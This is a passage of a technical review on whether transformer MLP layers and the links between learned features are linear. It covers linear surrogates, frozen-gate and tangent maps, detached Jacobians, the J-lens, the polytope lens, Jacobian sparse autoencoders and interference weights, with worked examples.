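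Direct evidence on gated MLP layers comes from a few smaller models. In llama-160m, Whipp found linear shares of 0.90 to 0.98 in layers 0, 3 and 11, and 0.37 to 0.59 in the others. The linear maps for the two TinyLlama-1.1B layers tested explained very little of the variance, and on new text they predicted the median output coordinate worse than a constant would.

A gated unit multiplies two functions of its input, so Whipp tested whether a quadratic term captures much of what a linear map misses. He added a term of rank 16 to the best linear map in all 36 layers of GPT-2, Pythia-160M and llama-160m. The explained share rose by less than 0.01 in the median layer and by at most 0.13, and the gain was unrelated to how much the linear map had left unexplained. In layer 0 of llama-160m, the term raised the share by only 0.002 but cut the increase in perplexity from 76 points to 43. *Transcoders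 Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) reports that adding a linear path to a sparse nonlinear model of Pythia-160M's MLP layers improved the fit.

Replacing several parts of a model at once raises perplexity more than the single-layer results suggest. In GPT-2 Medium, replacing one of four middle layers raises perplexity by up to 2.5%, so replacing all four should raise it by about 10% if the effects simply added. Balogh measured 17.9% before fine-tuning. Salfati replaced five blocks of Mistral 7B in sequence, and perplexity rose by 151 points. Each replacement adds error to the residual stream and also changes the inputs to later blocks. By the fifth replacement, the linear fit had fallen from 0.94 to 0.60.

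Shopkhoev, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *ReplaceMe*, avoided this build-up by fitting a single linear map to replace several consecutive blocks. They removed a quarter of Llama 3 8B and applied the map to the output of the last MLP layer before the removed blocks. Deleting the blocks without a map raised perplexity on LAMBADA from 3.1 to 2,217. With the map, it was 15.9 or 20.2, depending on the fitting method. The map reversed about three quarters of the increase in loss, but loss was at least 1.6 higher than in the original model.

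On multiple-choice and similar tests, the same model kept about 90% of its accuracy, but even the version with no map kept 82.5%. High benchmark accuracy therefore seems to be weak evidence that a linear map has preserved a model's computation. The results also depended on the text used to fit the map. Fitting on ordinary web pages gave a LAMBADA perplexity of 25.1 and an average accuracy of 58%, while fitting on a set of instructions and answers gave 15.9 and 63%.

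## What does a linear map computed at a single input show?

The surrogates that Balogh and Whipp fitted describe how a layer behaves across thousands of tokens. One can also compute a linear map from a single input, without fitting anything. The three common ways of doing this give the same map for some networks, but for others, one map can predict that an output will rise while another predicts that it will fall.

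### The exact piece, the tangent map and the frozen-gate map

*Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues, 2020) shows how to compute the exact linear map for the region of a ReLU network that contains a given input. The method runs the input through the network, sets the weights and biases of the units that are off to zero, and combines the remaining layers into a single matrix W and constant b. The on–off pattern also gives one inequality per unit, and together these define the region where the network computes Wx + b.

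Their example is XOR with inputs of −1 and 1, where the output should be 1 if the inputs differ and −1 if they match. This network solves it:

f(x, y) = ReLU(x + y + 2) − 2·ReLU(x + y) − 1.

(The paper prints the first bias as 1, which gives the wrong outputs.) At (1, 1) both units are on, so f = −x − y + 1. This formula holds wherever x + y ≥ 0, so it also gives the right output, 1, at (1, −1). At (−1, −1), outside that region, it gives 3 instead of −1.

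We can thus use the linear piece of a ReLU network to predict the network's output at other inputs in the same region. But the region may be too small to contain any other data. Sattelberg and colleagues note that a network usually has more regions than training examples.

A smooth network has no such regions. Its tangent map at an input x₀ is f(x₀) + J(x − x₀), where J is the Jacobian at x₀. The map therefore doesn't show how far from x₀ it remains accurate. The frozen-gate map instead keeps each gate at its value for x₀.

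In a ReLU network without biases, all three constructions give the same matrix, and J times the input equals the output exactly. Arcadia Science (2025) describes how researchers used this property in simple networks and image generators before extending the idea to language models.

For GELU, the frozen-gate map and the tangent map can have slopes of opposite sign. At z = −1, GELU outputs −0.159. Its gate is Φ(−1) = 0.159, so the frozen-gate map is 0.159z, with a positive slope. The true derivative is Φ(−1) − φ(−1) = 0.159 − 0.242 = −0.083. If z rises to −0.9, GELU's output falls to −0.166. The tangent map gives −0.167, but the frozen-gate map gives −0.143, an increase instead of a decrease. GELU decreases everywhere below about z = −0.75 while its gate stays positive, so the slopes have opposite signs throughout that range. If the pre-activation is standard normal, about 23% of inputs fall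 there.

The frozen-gate map is still useful for dividing the unit's actual output among its inputs, whereas the derivative measures how the output would respond to a small change in the input. If z = w·x, the map splits the output of −0.159 into one contribution per input, 0.159·w_j·x_j, and these add up exactly. The contributions don't measure the effect of changing an input, because that would also change the gate.

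### Freezing a whole language model

Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, applied the frozen-gate construction to models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, with up to 14 billion parameters. The method changes how the software computes derivatives and leaves the model's output as it was. It treats three kinds of quantity as constants, fixed at their values for one prompt x*:

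- **Normalisation:** x/√var(x) becomes x/√var(x*), a division by a fixed number.
- **Attention:** the attention weights stay fixed, so each position receives a fixed weighted sum of linear functions of the other positions.
- **Gated units:** a SwiGLU unit becomes Swish(w·x*) × (v·x), which is linear in x.

Differentiating this modified computation gives one matrix J_i for each input token, which Golden calls the detached Jacobian. The models' linear layers have no biases, so no constant is left over, and the output vector is

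y = J₁x₁ + J₂x₂ + … + J_kx_k,

where x_i is the embedding of token i. In double precision, this sum matched the model's output with a relative error below 10⁻¹³. Multiplying the ordinary Jacobian by the same embeddings gave a result nowhere near the output.

Freezing leaves out a good deal of how the model responds to its input. The true derivative of a SwiGLU unit without biases is

Swish(w·x)·v + Swish′(w·x)·(v·x)·w,

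and the frozen version keeps only the first term. If the input moves in a direction perpendicular to v, the frozen map predicts no change at all, however much w·x changes. Frozen attention similarly takes for granted which words the model attended to, although that may be the most interesting part of the computation.

Golden then examined the matrices with singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces ordered by size, each with one input direction and one output direction. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". The main input directions were closest to the embeddings of prompt words such as "bridge" and "Marin", along with some unrelated tokens. The main output directions decoded to possible next words, including "most" and "first".

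Qwen 3 14B continues the same prompt with "only". Its matrices for early layers decoded to nothing intelligible. By layer 25, the matrices decoded to words such as "bridge", "exit" and "highway", and later layers added "coast" and "deck".

A few singular components accounted for most of each matrix. Golden measured this with the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. A rank-one matrix has a stable rank of 1. Averaged over 100 short phrases, the matrix for the first token had a stable rank of 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B.

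### Why an exact match is not evidence

Since freezing guarantees a match in any such network, trained or not, the tiny error confirms only that Golden froze every nonlinear step correctly. Even without freezing anything, one can always find a matrix that reproduces a single output. For any function f and any non-zero input x,

[f(x)xᵀ/‖x‖²]·x = f(x)·(xᵀx)/‖x‖² = f(x).

Building this matrix requires only the input and the output, not the steps the network took between them. Infinitely many other matrices also map that input to the same output. An embedding in Llama 3.2 3B has 3,072 entries, so each token's matrix has about 9.4 million entries, but reproducing the output imposes only 3,072 equations on them.

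The product f = x₁x₂ shows how much the choice of map matters. A gated unit computes this product where its activation function is linear. We can compute the maps at (2, 3).

| Map | Coefficients | At (2, 3) | At (2.2, 3) | At (2, 3.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True function | | 6 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Tangent map, with its constant of −6 | (3, 2) | 6 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| x₁ frozen | (0, 2) | 6 | 6 | 6.6 |
| x₂ frozen | (3, 0) | 6 | 6.6 | 6 |
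| Half the Jacobian, no constant | (1.5, 1) | 6 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| f(x)xᵀ/‖x‖² | (0.92, 1.38) | 6 | 6.18 | 6.42 |

All five maps give the exact output at (2, 3). Freezing either x₁ or x₂ attributes the whole output to the other input. Only the other two columns can distinguish the maps, and only the tangent map is correct in both.

The ordinary Jacobian did so badly in Golden's comparison because the test multiplied it by the input and left out the constant. In the table, this would give 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12 instead of 6. With the constant included, the tangent map always reproduces the output at the input where it is computed.

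The results from the singular vectors are open to the same objection. For a prompt with several tokens, suppose token i is given the matrix f(x)x_iᵀ/(‖x₁‖² + … + ‖x_k‖²). Applied to their tokens' embeddings, these matrices also add up to the right output. Each has a stable rank of exactly 1. Its input direction is the embedding of token i, and its output direction is the model's output vector, which by definition decodes to the predicted next words. So low rank, prompt words on the input side and candidate predictions on the output side would appear even if the matrix contained no information about the computation. The smaller pieces, with words like "highway" and "coast", go beyond this, but judging how much they add requires a comparison with these trivial matrices.

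Golden tried the matrices on other inputs in a pilot with one example from each of three models. He took the matrix for an intermediate layer on the phrase "The Golden Gate", multiplied it by the embeddings of a new prompt, and mixed the result into that layer's activations. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. He regards this as validation that the matrix captures meaning. But the trivial matrix, applied to any new input, returns a multiple of the old activation vector. Adding such a vector is an established way to steer a model towards a topic, and it doesn't require knowing how the model computed the vector.

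Golden doesn't claim that the maps hold for nearby inputs, but argues that this matters less for language models because their inputs are always embeddings of actual tokens, never points in between. But replacing one word with another also changes the input, and the map isn't meant to hold for the new input. Golden presents the method as a way to interpret individual predictions, and suggests computing the maps for many predictions and looking for patterns among them. In a 2026 comment, he says its purpose is to capture how the model computes a representation for a particular input, rather than to find which representations exist. This is accurate if the gates and attention weights are taken as given, since the map doesn't explain their values.

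### Tracing a feature back through an MLP layer

The tangent map has been more useful for predicting what activates a feature in a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is trained to reconstruct activations by combining a few features out of many. Each feature is a direction that ideally represents one property of the text. Features read from an MLP layer's output usually depend on many units, so tracing one back unit by unit is impractical. Researchers have instead taken the derivative of a feature's pre-activation with respect to the layer's input, on a prompt where the feature is strongly active. This gives a single vector in the residual stream, and its dot product with each token's embedding ranks the vocabulary by how strongly each token should activate the feature.

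The researchers tested this on five features in one- and two-layer transformers with GELU units. One feature responded to an opening bracket followed by an apostrophe, as in computer code. The ranking put that token first, but also gave a high score to an unrelated Hindi character. When the researchers ran the model on that character, the feature responded, though more weakly. The examples that activated the feature most had not suggested this. A map computed on one prompt had therefore correctly predicted something surprising about another, which is evidence that an exact match at the original prompt could not provide.

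Other predictions failed. For a feature that responded to the ending of words like "doesn't", the linear map implied that attention contributed little (0.34 in one example), but replacing the attention output with that from a different prompt changed the feature's activation by 1.12. In the two-layer model, the map predicted that the token "VERY" would activate a feature for quotation marks. Moving the input part of the way towards "VERY" raised the activation, but moving it further lowered the activation again.

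As a broader check, the researchers used ablation, removing the contributions of individual components and comparing the effect on each feature with the map's prediction. The two generally agreed on prompts where the feature was strongly active. Agreement was weaker on a wider range of prompts, and it dropped sharply for the two-layer feature. Freezing the normalisation step improved the predictions for some features but made them useless for another.

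The derivatives vary in a similar way. In the two-layer model, the average cosine similarity between derivatives at different prompts was 0.70 among the 24 prompts with the highest activations of the feature, 0.31 among the 24 with the lowest, and 0.11 between the two groups. A derivative computed where a feature is active can therefore approximate the derivatives at other inputs where it is active, but it is a poor approximation at inputs where the feature is inactive.

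If derivatives at similar inputs roughly agree, one can average them. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which averages derivatives over ordinary text. According to *jspace-lenses*, an open replication, each layer's matrix is the mean derivative of the final residual stream with respect to that layer's residual stream, taken over pairs of positions in about 1,000 prompts. Multiplying an activation from that layer by the matrix and decoding the result gives a list of words that the activation makes more likely later in the text.

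*Anthropic's J-Lens a research engineer's analysis* explains that averaging Jacobians removes noise from individual prompts and tokens, whereas Golden's method aims to capture the prompt-specific part. If the activations were normally distributed, the average Jacobian would equal the best linear fit, by Stein's lemma. The lens therefore resembles a map fitted to a dataset more than one computed at a single input.

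The J-lens doesn't always work. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found it worse than the older logit lens, which decodes intermediate activations without an added matrix, at identifying the correct next word. That test fitted the J-lens on at most 150 sequences, so too little data could be part of the reason.

### Plateaus and regions

A derivative is least reliable where the network's output changes in sudden steps, as GPT-2 Large's sometimes does. In one set of experiments, researchers took two prompts that differed only in the last token. They gradually moved the early activations at that token from the first prompt's values to the second's, and ran the rest of the model at each step. For some pairs the output changed steadily, but for others it stayed close to the first prompt's output for much of the path, then switched quickly to the second's and stayed there. These flat stretches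 are called activation plateaus.

The logistic curve f(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−20(t − 0.5))), with t running from 0 to 1, illustrates the error this can cause. The slope at t = 0 is about 0.0009, so the tangent there predicts a total change of about 0.0009, although the output rises by nearly 1. The slope at t = 0.5 is 5, so the tangent there overstates the total change fivefold.

The plateaus in GPT-2 Large came mainly from the MLP layers. Holding the MLP outputs constant along the path removed the plateaus, while holding the attention outputs constant made little difference. The plateaus became sharper with each layer and also appeared in a version of the model without the usual normalisation. The MLP layers' Jacobians were largest at the switch, where more units than usual also changed the sign of their output. However, the points along the path are artificial, and real text may never produce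 activations near its middle. The plateaus show that a tangent map can fail between two realistic inputs, but not how often it does so in practice.

Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, argue that such steps call for a different basic unit of description. Researchers usually describe a network's activations in terms of directions, and treat a vector's length as the strength of a feature. Doubling an activation vector would only double its effects in a linear network, but in a ReLU network it can switch later units on or off and so change which features appear. A direction therefore has a fixed meaning only within some range, which can't be determined from the direction alone.

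"Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens" proposes using a network's linear regions, which are polytopes, to find features. Each region is identified by a binary code of which units are on. Regions that share a face differ in whether a single unit is on, so their linear maps are usually similar, and a group of neighbouring regions could act as one feature.

Black and colleagues' evidence supports part of this. When they grouped activations from GPT-2 and an image classifier by their on–off codes, the groups tended to have one recognisable meaning. Slightly more region boundaries separated activations from images of different classes than activations from images of the same class, especially in later layers. They also expected many boundaries wherever scaling up an activation changed the predicted class, but the class also changed in places with few boundaries. And they found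 directions in GPT-2 that kept a consistent meaning across many regions, as a description in terms of directions would predict.

The main drawback is the number of regions. Giving a separate matrix for each region describes a ReLU network completely, but doesn't make the description any shorter. Grouping the regions may help. Sattelberg and colleagues merged the linear pieces of trained networks into clusters and kept much of the accuracy. Black and colleagues write that they aren't sure the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. In GELU networks such as GPT-2, the regions are also only approximate, because GELU switches on gradually.

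### Frozen steps in circuit tracing

Circuit tracing also computes its linear maps one prompt at a time, but the maps don't have to describe the whole model. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) explains that the method replaces the MLP layers with transcoders, which imitate a layer's output using a small number of active features. The method then draws a graph from the prompt's tokens through these features to the possible next words, with a weight on each connection.

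*DifFRACT* (2026) adapts the method to an image generator. It runs the model once as normal and records the attention weights, normalisation factors, feature activations and transcoder errors. It then works backwards from a target feature with the attention weights and normalisation factors frozen and the MLP outputs held constant, so derivatives pass only through the residual stream, attention and normalisation. Because these steps are all linear, the target's pre-activation is exactly the sum of contributions from earlier features, input embeddings and transcoder errors, plus a constant from the biases.

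Circuit tracing and Golden's approach put the nonlinearity in different places. Golden freezes the gates inside each MLP layer and lets the derivative pass through, while circuit tracing stops at the features and treats each one as a separate node with its own recorded activation. The resulting graph includes intermediate steps that a single matrix from input to output does not show, but it is equally specific to one input. A graph in *DifFRACT* explains one feature, at one position and one step of generating the image.

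The split is again exact by construction. *ADAG* (2026), which automates the description of such graphs for models including Llama 3.1 8B, states that in each layer of its replacement model, multiplying every residual-stream activation by its derivative and adding up the products gives the output score of a candidate word. This isn't enough to establish the individual contributions, since in the x₁x₂ example several incompatible splits also add up to 6.

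*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* describes the connection weights as causal contributions, which holds within the frozen model. In the original model, suppressing a feature may also change where later layers attend, and the frozen graph leaves this out. Checking a weight therefore requires changing the feature in the original model and letting attention and normalisation respond. *ADAG* includes steering experiments on a mathematics dataset that multiply an activation by 0 to remove it or by 2 to double it. If the frozen graph described the original model well over that range, removing a feature and doubling it would change the output by equal amounts in opposite directions.

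## Are the links between learned features linear?

Researchers can also test whether a single MLP layer links features linearly. To do this, they train two sparse autoencoders, one on the layer's inputs and one on its outputs. The first encoder turns an input x into a list of feature activations s, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder turns the list back into an approximation of x. The MLP layer processes this approximation, and the second encoder turns the result into output features t:

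s → decoder → MLP layer → encoder → t

If this function were linear, one table of weights would describe how the layer computes every output feature from the input features. The decoder is linear, and so is the encoder except for its last step, which sets most features to zero. Any other nonlinearity must come from the MLP layer's activation function.

### Fitting a linear map between features

In an early experiment on Pythia-70M, researchers tried to learn such a table directly. Using features from before and after the MLP in five layers, they trained a linear map and, for comparison, a small nonlinear network to predict t from s. The network had the lower average error, but the linear map did almost as well for most individual features. The table gives the share of output features for which the linear map's squared error, scaled for the size of the layer's activations, exceeded the network's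 by less than 0.001.

| Layer | Features within 0.001 | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 0.14 |
| 2 | 96% | 0.34 |
| 3 | 97% | 0.046 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.053 |
| 5 | 99.1% | 1.56 |

The researchers called the threshold somewhat arbitrary, and a rare feature can pass it easily. If a feature is active on one token in 10,000, with an activation of 3, its mean square is 0.0009, so even a map that always predicted zero would pass. Layer 5 has the highest share of passing features in the table, although the linear map's average error there was especially high. A single feature with a difference of 1.56 caused most of that error, and the next largest difference was 0.012. Several of the worst-fitting features had very high activations on the first few tokens of a text or on its first punctuation mark.

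Adding a penalty on the size of the weights made some of the formulas easy to read. One output feature was approximately 0.26 × "former" + 0.23 × "old" + 0.10 × "young", where each quoted term describes the text on which an input feature is active. Another was 0.68 × "said" − 0.21 × "said after a quotation". The terms in the second formula cancel only if the quotation feature is more than three times as active as the general "said" feature.

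These formulas describe correlations. The same method also predicted many features of the attention output from features at the same position, although attention is meant to bring in information from other positions. So a good fit between two sets of features is weak evidence that the layer computes one from the other.

### Changing one feature at a time

Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, changed input features and recorded what happened to the output features. They also trained the two autoencoders together, so that each output feature would depend on only a few input features. Their training loss was

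loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² + (λ/k²) × Σ |J_ij|,

where x̂ and ŷ are the reconstructions of the layer's input and output, and J_ij is the derivative of output feature i with respect to input feature j. Each autoencoder keeps the k = 32 largest activations for each token and sets the rest to zero. At most 1,024 entries of J can then be non-zero, out of about a billion possible pairs. For the active features,

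J = E W₂ D W₁ C.

The columns of C are the directions of the active input features, the rows of E are the encoder weights of the active output features, and D holds the slopes of the MLP units. J is therefore the layer's derivative, written in terms of features.

With λ = 0.5 on Pythia-410M, J became much sparser, but reconstruction and next-token prediction got only slightly worse. The features scored about as well as those of ordinary sparse autoencoders on an automatic measure of interpretability.

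A derivative describes only small changes, so Farnik and colleagues also tested larger ones. They took the features active on one token, varied a single input feature from zero to at least 5 (the median activation was 2.5) while holding the others fixed, and recorded how one active output feature responded. Of 10,000 such input-output functions, 88% were linear, 10% had the shape of a JumpReLU, which stays at zero up to a threshold and then jumps to a straight line, and 2% had some other shape. When they lowered an input feature by 1, J predicted the size of the change in the output feature almost exactly for 97.7% of 10 million pairs. In most of the exceptions, the change switched the output feature off.

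A GELU layer is smooth, so a jump can only come from the output autoencoder, which keeps the 32 largest feature activations and sets the rest to zero. Many of the nonlinear links may therefore reflect this selection rule more than the MLP.

### Why so many links pass the test

A function can be linear in each feature separately and still be far from linear in all of them together. If t = s₁ × s₂, then t is a linear function of s₁ for any fixed s₂, and of s₂ for any fixed s₁. Suppose each feature independently has the value 1 on 10% of tokens and 0 on the rest. The best linear fit to t then explains only 18% of its variance, because the slope for s₁ depends on whether s₂ is active.

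The slopes in real layers also change with context. In layer 15 of Pythia-410M, Farnik and colleagues report a median absolute slope of about 0.0007 across pairs of features. The slope for a given pair varied between tokens, with a median standard deviation of about 0.0003, or nearly 40% of the median slope. In two smaller models, the ratio was about 25%. These figures probably understate the variation, since the median pair occurred only two to six times in the sample. An MLP layer can thus have mostly linear links but a low linear share, as in the second MLP layer of Pythia-160M, where Whipp found a share of 0.45.

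Moving one feature out of 32 is also a fairly small change. Suppose a GELU unit's pre-activation is a sum of 32 independent contributions of equal size and has a standard deviation of 1. Moving one contribution from zero to twice its normal size changes the pre-activation by 2/√32, or about 0.35. Over an interval of that width, a straight line explains 99.5% of the variation in GELU's output, even near zero, where GELU curves most. An MLP layer with random weights might therefore pass this test too, so attributing the 88% to training requires a random-weight control.

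The sample probably includes many links that are almost flat. At the median slope in Pythia-410M, removing an input feature with an activation of 2.5 would change the output feature by less than 0.002. A flat function is linear, and a derivative near zero correctly predicts almost no change. Weighting each link by the size of its effect would be more informative.

Some links are strong. One, with a slope of up to 0.40, joins two features that are both active just before the "'t" in words such as "didn't". In the top example, the input feature reaches 19.4 and the output feature 6.2. If the slope stayed at 0.40 from zero, this input alone would contribute 7.7, more than the output feature's entire activation. Here the MLP layer seems to pass on a feature that was already present.

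### Does training make the links sparser?

Farnik and colleagues compared how sparse J was in trained and randomised transformers, but not how linear the links were. J had fewer large entries in the trained models, with or without the Jacobian penalty, and the penalty had a larger effect in those models. This is evidence that training organises the links between features. In earlier work, by contrast, ordinary sparse autoencoders had received similar interpretability scores on trained and randomised transformers.

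The comparison with randomised models counts entries of J above fixed thresholds, so multiplying all the output features by ten would raise the count without changing which features depend on which. To check for this problem with the penalty, Farnik and colleagues computed several norms of J, some of which depend more on its largest entries, and concluded that the penalty shrinks J slightly but mostly makes it sparser. The same check would make the comparison with randomised models more convincing.

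To measure sparsity, Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025), in *SCALAR*, ranked the links between two autoencoders by estimated importance, removed more and more of them, and recorded how far the model's output moved from the original. The score is the area under the resulting curve, so a lower score means that fewer links are enough to keep the output close to the original.

In a toy model with 216,000 parameters, Jacobian autoencoders lowered the total score by 8.5% compared with ordinary ones. The score fell by 25% and 10% in the two middle layers but rose by 14% in the last layer. In the first layer it rose about sevenfold from a very low starting value, a rise that Fillingham and colleagues attribute to poor tuning. These results suggest that shrinking the derivatives reduces the number of links a model needs only modestly, at least in a very small model, though the benchmark doesn't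 test linearity.

### Rules that choose among linear maps

Some newer designs make the split between linear maps and nonlinear choices explicit. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, replace an MLP layer with

f(x) = Σ φ(e_t·x − b_t) × U_tV_t x.

Each matrix U_tV_t is a low-rank linear map. The factor in front of it determines how strongly the map applies, and is zero for most inputs. The Anthropic researchers train this mixture to imitate an existing layer, as with a transcoder.

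The motivation for linear units came partly from arithmetic. Transcoders had represented addition as a lookup table, with separate features for facts such as "6 + 9 ends in 5". If a model stores numbers in a geometric arrangement, a few linear transformations could replace many table entries.

On the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the mixtures had lower error than transcoders with the same number of parameters and active components. The smallest mixtures outperformed transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much compute. In another model, with 18 layers, the mixtures' Jacobians matched the original layer's more closely than the transcoders' did. Lindsey and colleagues present these results as preliminary.

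However, comparing transcoders and mixtures of linear transforms with the same number of active components gives the mixtures an advantage. A transcoder feature writes along one direction, whereas the transforms had ranks from 32 to 512, with an average of about 83 in the mix that Lindsey and colleagues used. Ten active transforms can therefore do far more than ten active features, and they also take more work to describe. It was often clear what activated a transform, such as full stops or Spanish text, but its effect on its input was harder to interpret. When the researchers listed the features that each transform connected most strongly, they could make little sense of the pairs.

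Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, builds the split into the language model itself. A gating network scores a large pool of neurons and selects a few of them, eight in his experiments, for each token. The layer's output is

Σ g_i × (w_i·x) × u_i,

where the sum runs over the selected neurons, g_i is a neuron's score, and w_i and u_i are its input and output weights. The full layer adds up several such sums. No activation function acts on w_i·x.

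In models with 1.2 billion parameters, this layer reached a perplexity of 18.19. Adding an activation function to the neurons worsened it to 21.09 with ReLU, 20.84 with GELU and 20.64 with Swish. This may be because ReLU sets a selected neuron's output to zero whenever w_i·x is negative, which wastes one of only eight selections.

Schug points out that the layer is linear once the scores are fixed. But apart from the selection step, the scores also depend linearly on x. As long as the same neurons stay selected, each term is a product of two linear functions of x, so the layer is quadratic. The mixtures of transforms are also quadratic while the set of active transforms stays the same, if φ is a ReLU or a similar function. Either design is linear only if the strength of each map is held fixed, as well as the choice of maps.

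Bilinear layers are gated layers with the activation function removed, so each unit outputs (w·x) × (v·x). This removes the selection but keeps the output quadratic. Without biases, doubling x multiplies the output by four. In Shazeer's comparison of gated layers, models with bilinear layers predicted text better than models with ReLU or GELU layers, though not as well as those with SwiGLU. A network can therefore do without activation functions in its MLP layers if those layers use multiplication.

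Each output coordinate of a bilinear layer equals xᵀQx, where x is the input and Q is a fixed symmetric matrix. This can be expanded as Σ λ_i (q_i·x)², where q_i and λ_i are the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of Q, so one can analyse the layer from its weights alone. The disadvantage is that the weights apply to pairs of input features, and with 32,000 input features, each output feature has about 500 million possible pairs.

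### Passing features on or computing new ones?

The links between features may look linear because the network passes features on linearly and computes by selecting which features are active. The apparent linearity may instead come from how researchers trained the dictionary of features and chose what to vary.

Even if the first reading is right, the linear links leave much of the computation unexplained. Take an output feature t = ReLU(s₁ + s₂ − 3), where each input feature is either 0 or 2. It is active only when both inputs are, so it computes a logical AND. Whenever it is active, both links have a slope of 1, just as they would for a feature that added its inputs. Only the threshold distinguishes the two features. The test by Farnik and colleagues would count such links among the 10% with a JumpReLU shape, so that 10% may contain much of the layer's logic.

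Schug's model can be used to test directly how much depends on the choice of maps. On a small model trained on children's stories, he used prompts such as "The turtle was", where the expected next word is "slow". He replaced the gating scores with those from a prompt about a different noun and let the rest of the computation run as usual. This moved the prediction only moderately towards the other noun's adjective. The effect was stronger at the noun than at the last word, and much stronger when he replaced the scores in all four layers instead of one. The choice of maps encodes part of the fact, and Schug suggests that other parts of the network, such as the embeddings, may encode the rest. Because this model was built around such a choice, the result doesn't establish how ordinary MLP layers work.

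Direct evidence also supports the second reading. The share of linear links was noticeably higher with Jacobian autoencoders than with ordinary ones, so some of the linearity comes from how the dictionary was trained. The dictionary's features may also reflect the network less than they seem to. In experiments from 2026, sparse autoencoders with some weights frozen at random values scored 0.69 on a probing test and 0.73 on a causal editing test, while fully trained ones scored 0.72 on both.

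On balance, the results support the claim that, near a typical token in these Pythia models, the slope of a link usually predicts the effect of changing one input feature. They don't establish that one fixed set of slopes describes the layer. A direct test would be to change many input features together and compare the result with the sum of the effects of changing each one separately.

### Which weights between features matter?

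A link can be exactly linear and still have no useful effect. Features share a limited number of dimensions, so their directions overlap. For example, if three features are represented by unit vectors spaced evenly in a plane, each pair has a dot product of −1/2, so a component that reads one feature also responds to the other two, even if the features are unrelated. Weights that arise from this overlap and are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour are called interference weights.

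*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026) examines interference weights in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. The model has no normalisation steps, so each path between two nonlinear steps is a fixed product of matrices. The Anthropic researchers used features from a transcoder instead of from paired autoencoders, and calculated all of the roughly 331 million weights that connect tokens, positions, features and output scores.

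They measured two properties of each weight. Its effectiveness is roughly how far the model's predictions would move without it:

effectiveness = ½ × E[Var_p(a)],

where a lists the weight's contributions to the scores of all possible next tokens, and the variance uses the model's predicted probabilities p. Its helpfulness is how much the loss rises when they remove it, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness.

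The size of a weight was a poor guide to both. When the model completes "ACETYLCHOLINE", it has to predict "E" after the token "IN". But the largest direct weight from "IN" promotes the token "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight can only make predictions worse. It does little damage because other paths outweigh it, and it is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". In other cases the largest weights were useful, as with a feature for Chinese text that promoted the first bytes of Chinese characters.

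Two large effects can also cancel. For a feature that is active on line breaks in computer code, the largest positive weights came from token positions. Position also affected the feature through attention, in almost exactly the opposite way, so the two effects added up to a nearly constant value. Either set of weights alone would have made the feature seem to depend on position.

Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, from roughly 3.38, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. The most effective weights were nearly all helpful. The figure of 88% counts all links equally, so it combines a minority that matter with many that barely affect the output. Farnik and colleagues avoid some useless links by sampling only features active on the same token, but their count doesn't distinguish helpful links from harmful ones.

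Removing interference still left a complex model. In a random sample of weights, nearly half were helpful on average, but the researchers estimate that 2.4% of the model's weights provide 90% of the total helpfulness. That is still about 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original transformer.

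## Does a single linear unit have a meaning of its own?

Researchers often describe a layer's units one at a time, for example by saying that a unit detects plural nouns. If several units in a layer are linear on every relevant input, the function they compute together doesn't determine these descriptions, because other sets of units with different descriptions would compute exactly the same thing.

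### Two networks with the same outputs

Suppose k units are linear on all relevant inputs. Together they contribute W₂(W₁x + b₁) to the layer's output. For any invertible k-by-k matrix M, one can replace the input weights W₁ with MW₁ and the output weights W₂ with W₂M⁻¹. Since

(W₂M⁻¹)(MW₁) = W₂W₁,

the output depends on x exactly as before. The units' biases may have to change to keep every unit linear, and the output bias can absorb the difference. The function therefore fixes only the product W₂W₁ and a constant.

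Two units are enough for an example. Let x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and let

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 2)

h₂ = ReLU(x₂ + 2)

y = 3h₁ + h₂.

Both pre-activations range from 1 to 3, so both units are always on and y = 3x₁ + x₂ + 8. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives a second network:

g₁ = ReLU((x₁ + x₂)/√2 + 2)

g₂ = ReLU((x₂ − x₁)/√2 + 2)

y = 2√2·g₁ − √2·g₂ + 8 − 2√2.

Here the pre-activations range from 0.59 to 3.41, so these units are always on too, and multiplying out gives 3x₁ + x₂ + 8 again. Unit 1 reads x₁ in the first network and the sum of the inputs in the second, but the outputs are identical throughout the domain. (Rotating the biases as well would have given g₂ a bias of zero, and it would have switched off for half of the inputs.)

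| | Original | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 reads | x₁ | (x₁ + x₂)/√2 |
| Output at (1, 0) | 11 | 11 |
| Output at (1, 0), unit 1 held at its average of 2 | 8 | 9 |
| Output at (1, 0), unit 1 set to zero | 2 | 3.34 |
| Output at (−3, 0), outside the domain | 2 | −0.66 |
| Sum of squared weights | 12 | 12 |
| Sum of absolute weights | 6 | 7.07 |

Even the number of units is arbitrary. The single unit ReLU(3x₁ + x₂ + 5) is always on in this domain, and adding 3 to its output gives y. Folding the units into the next layer would remove them altogether.

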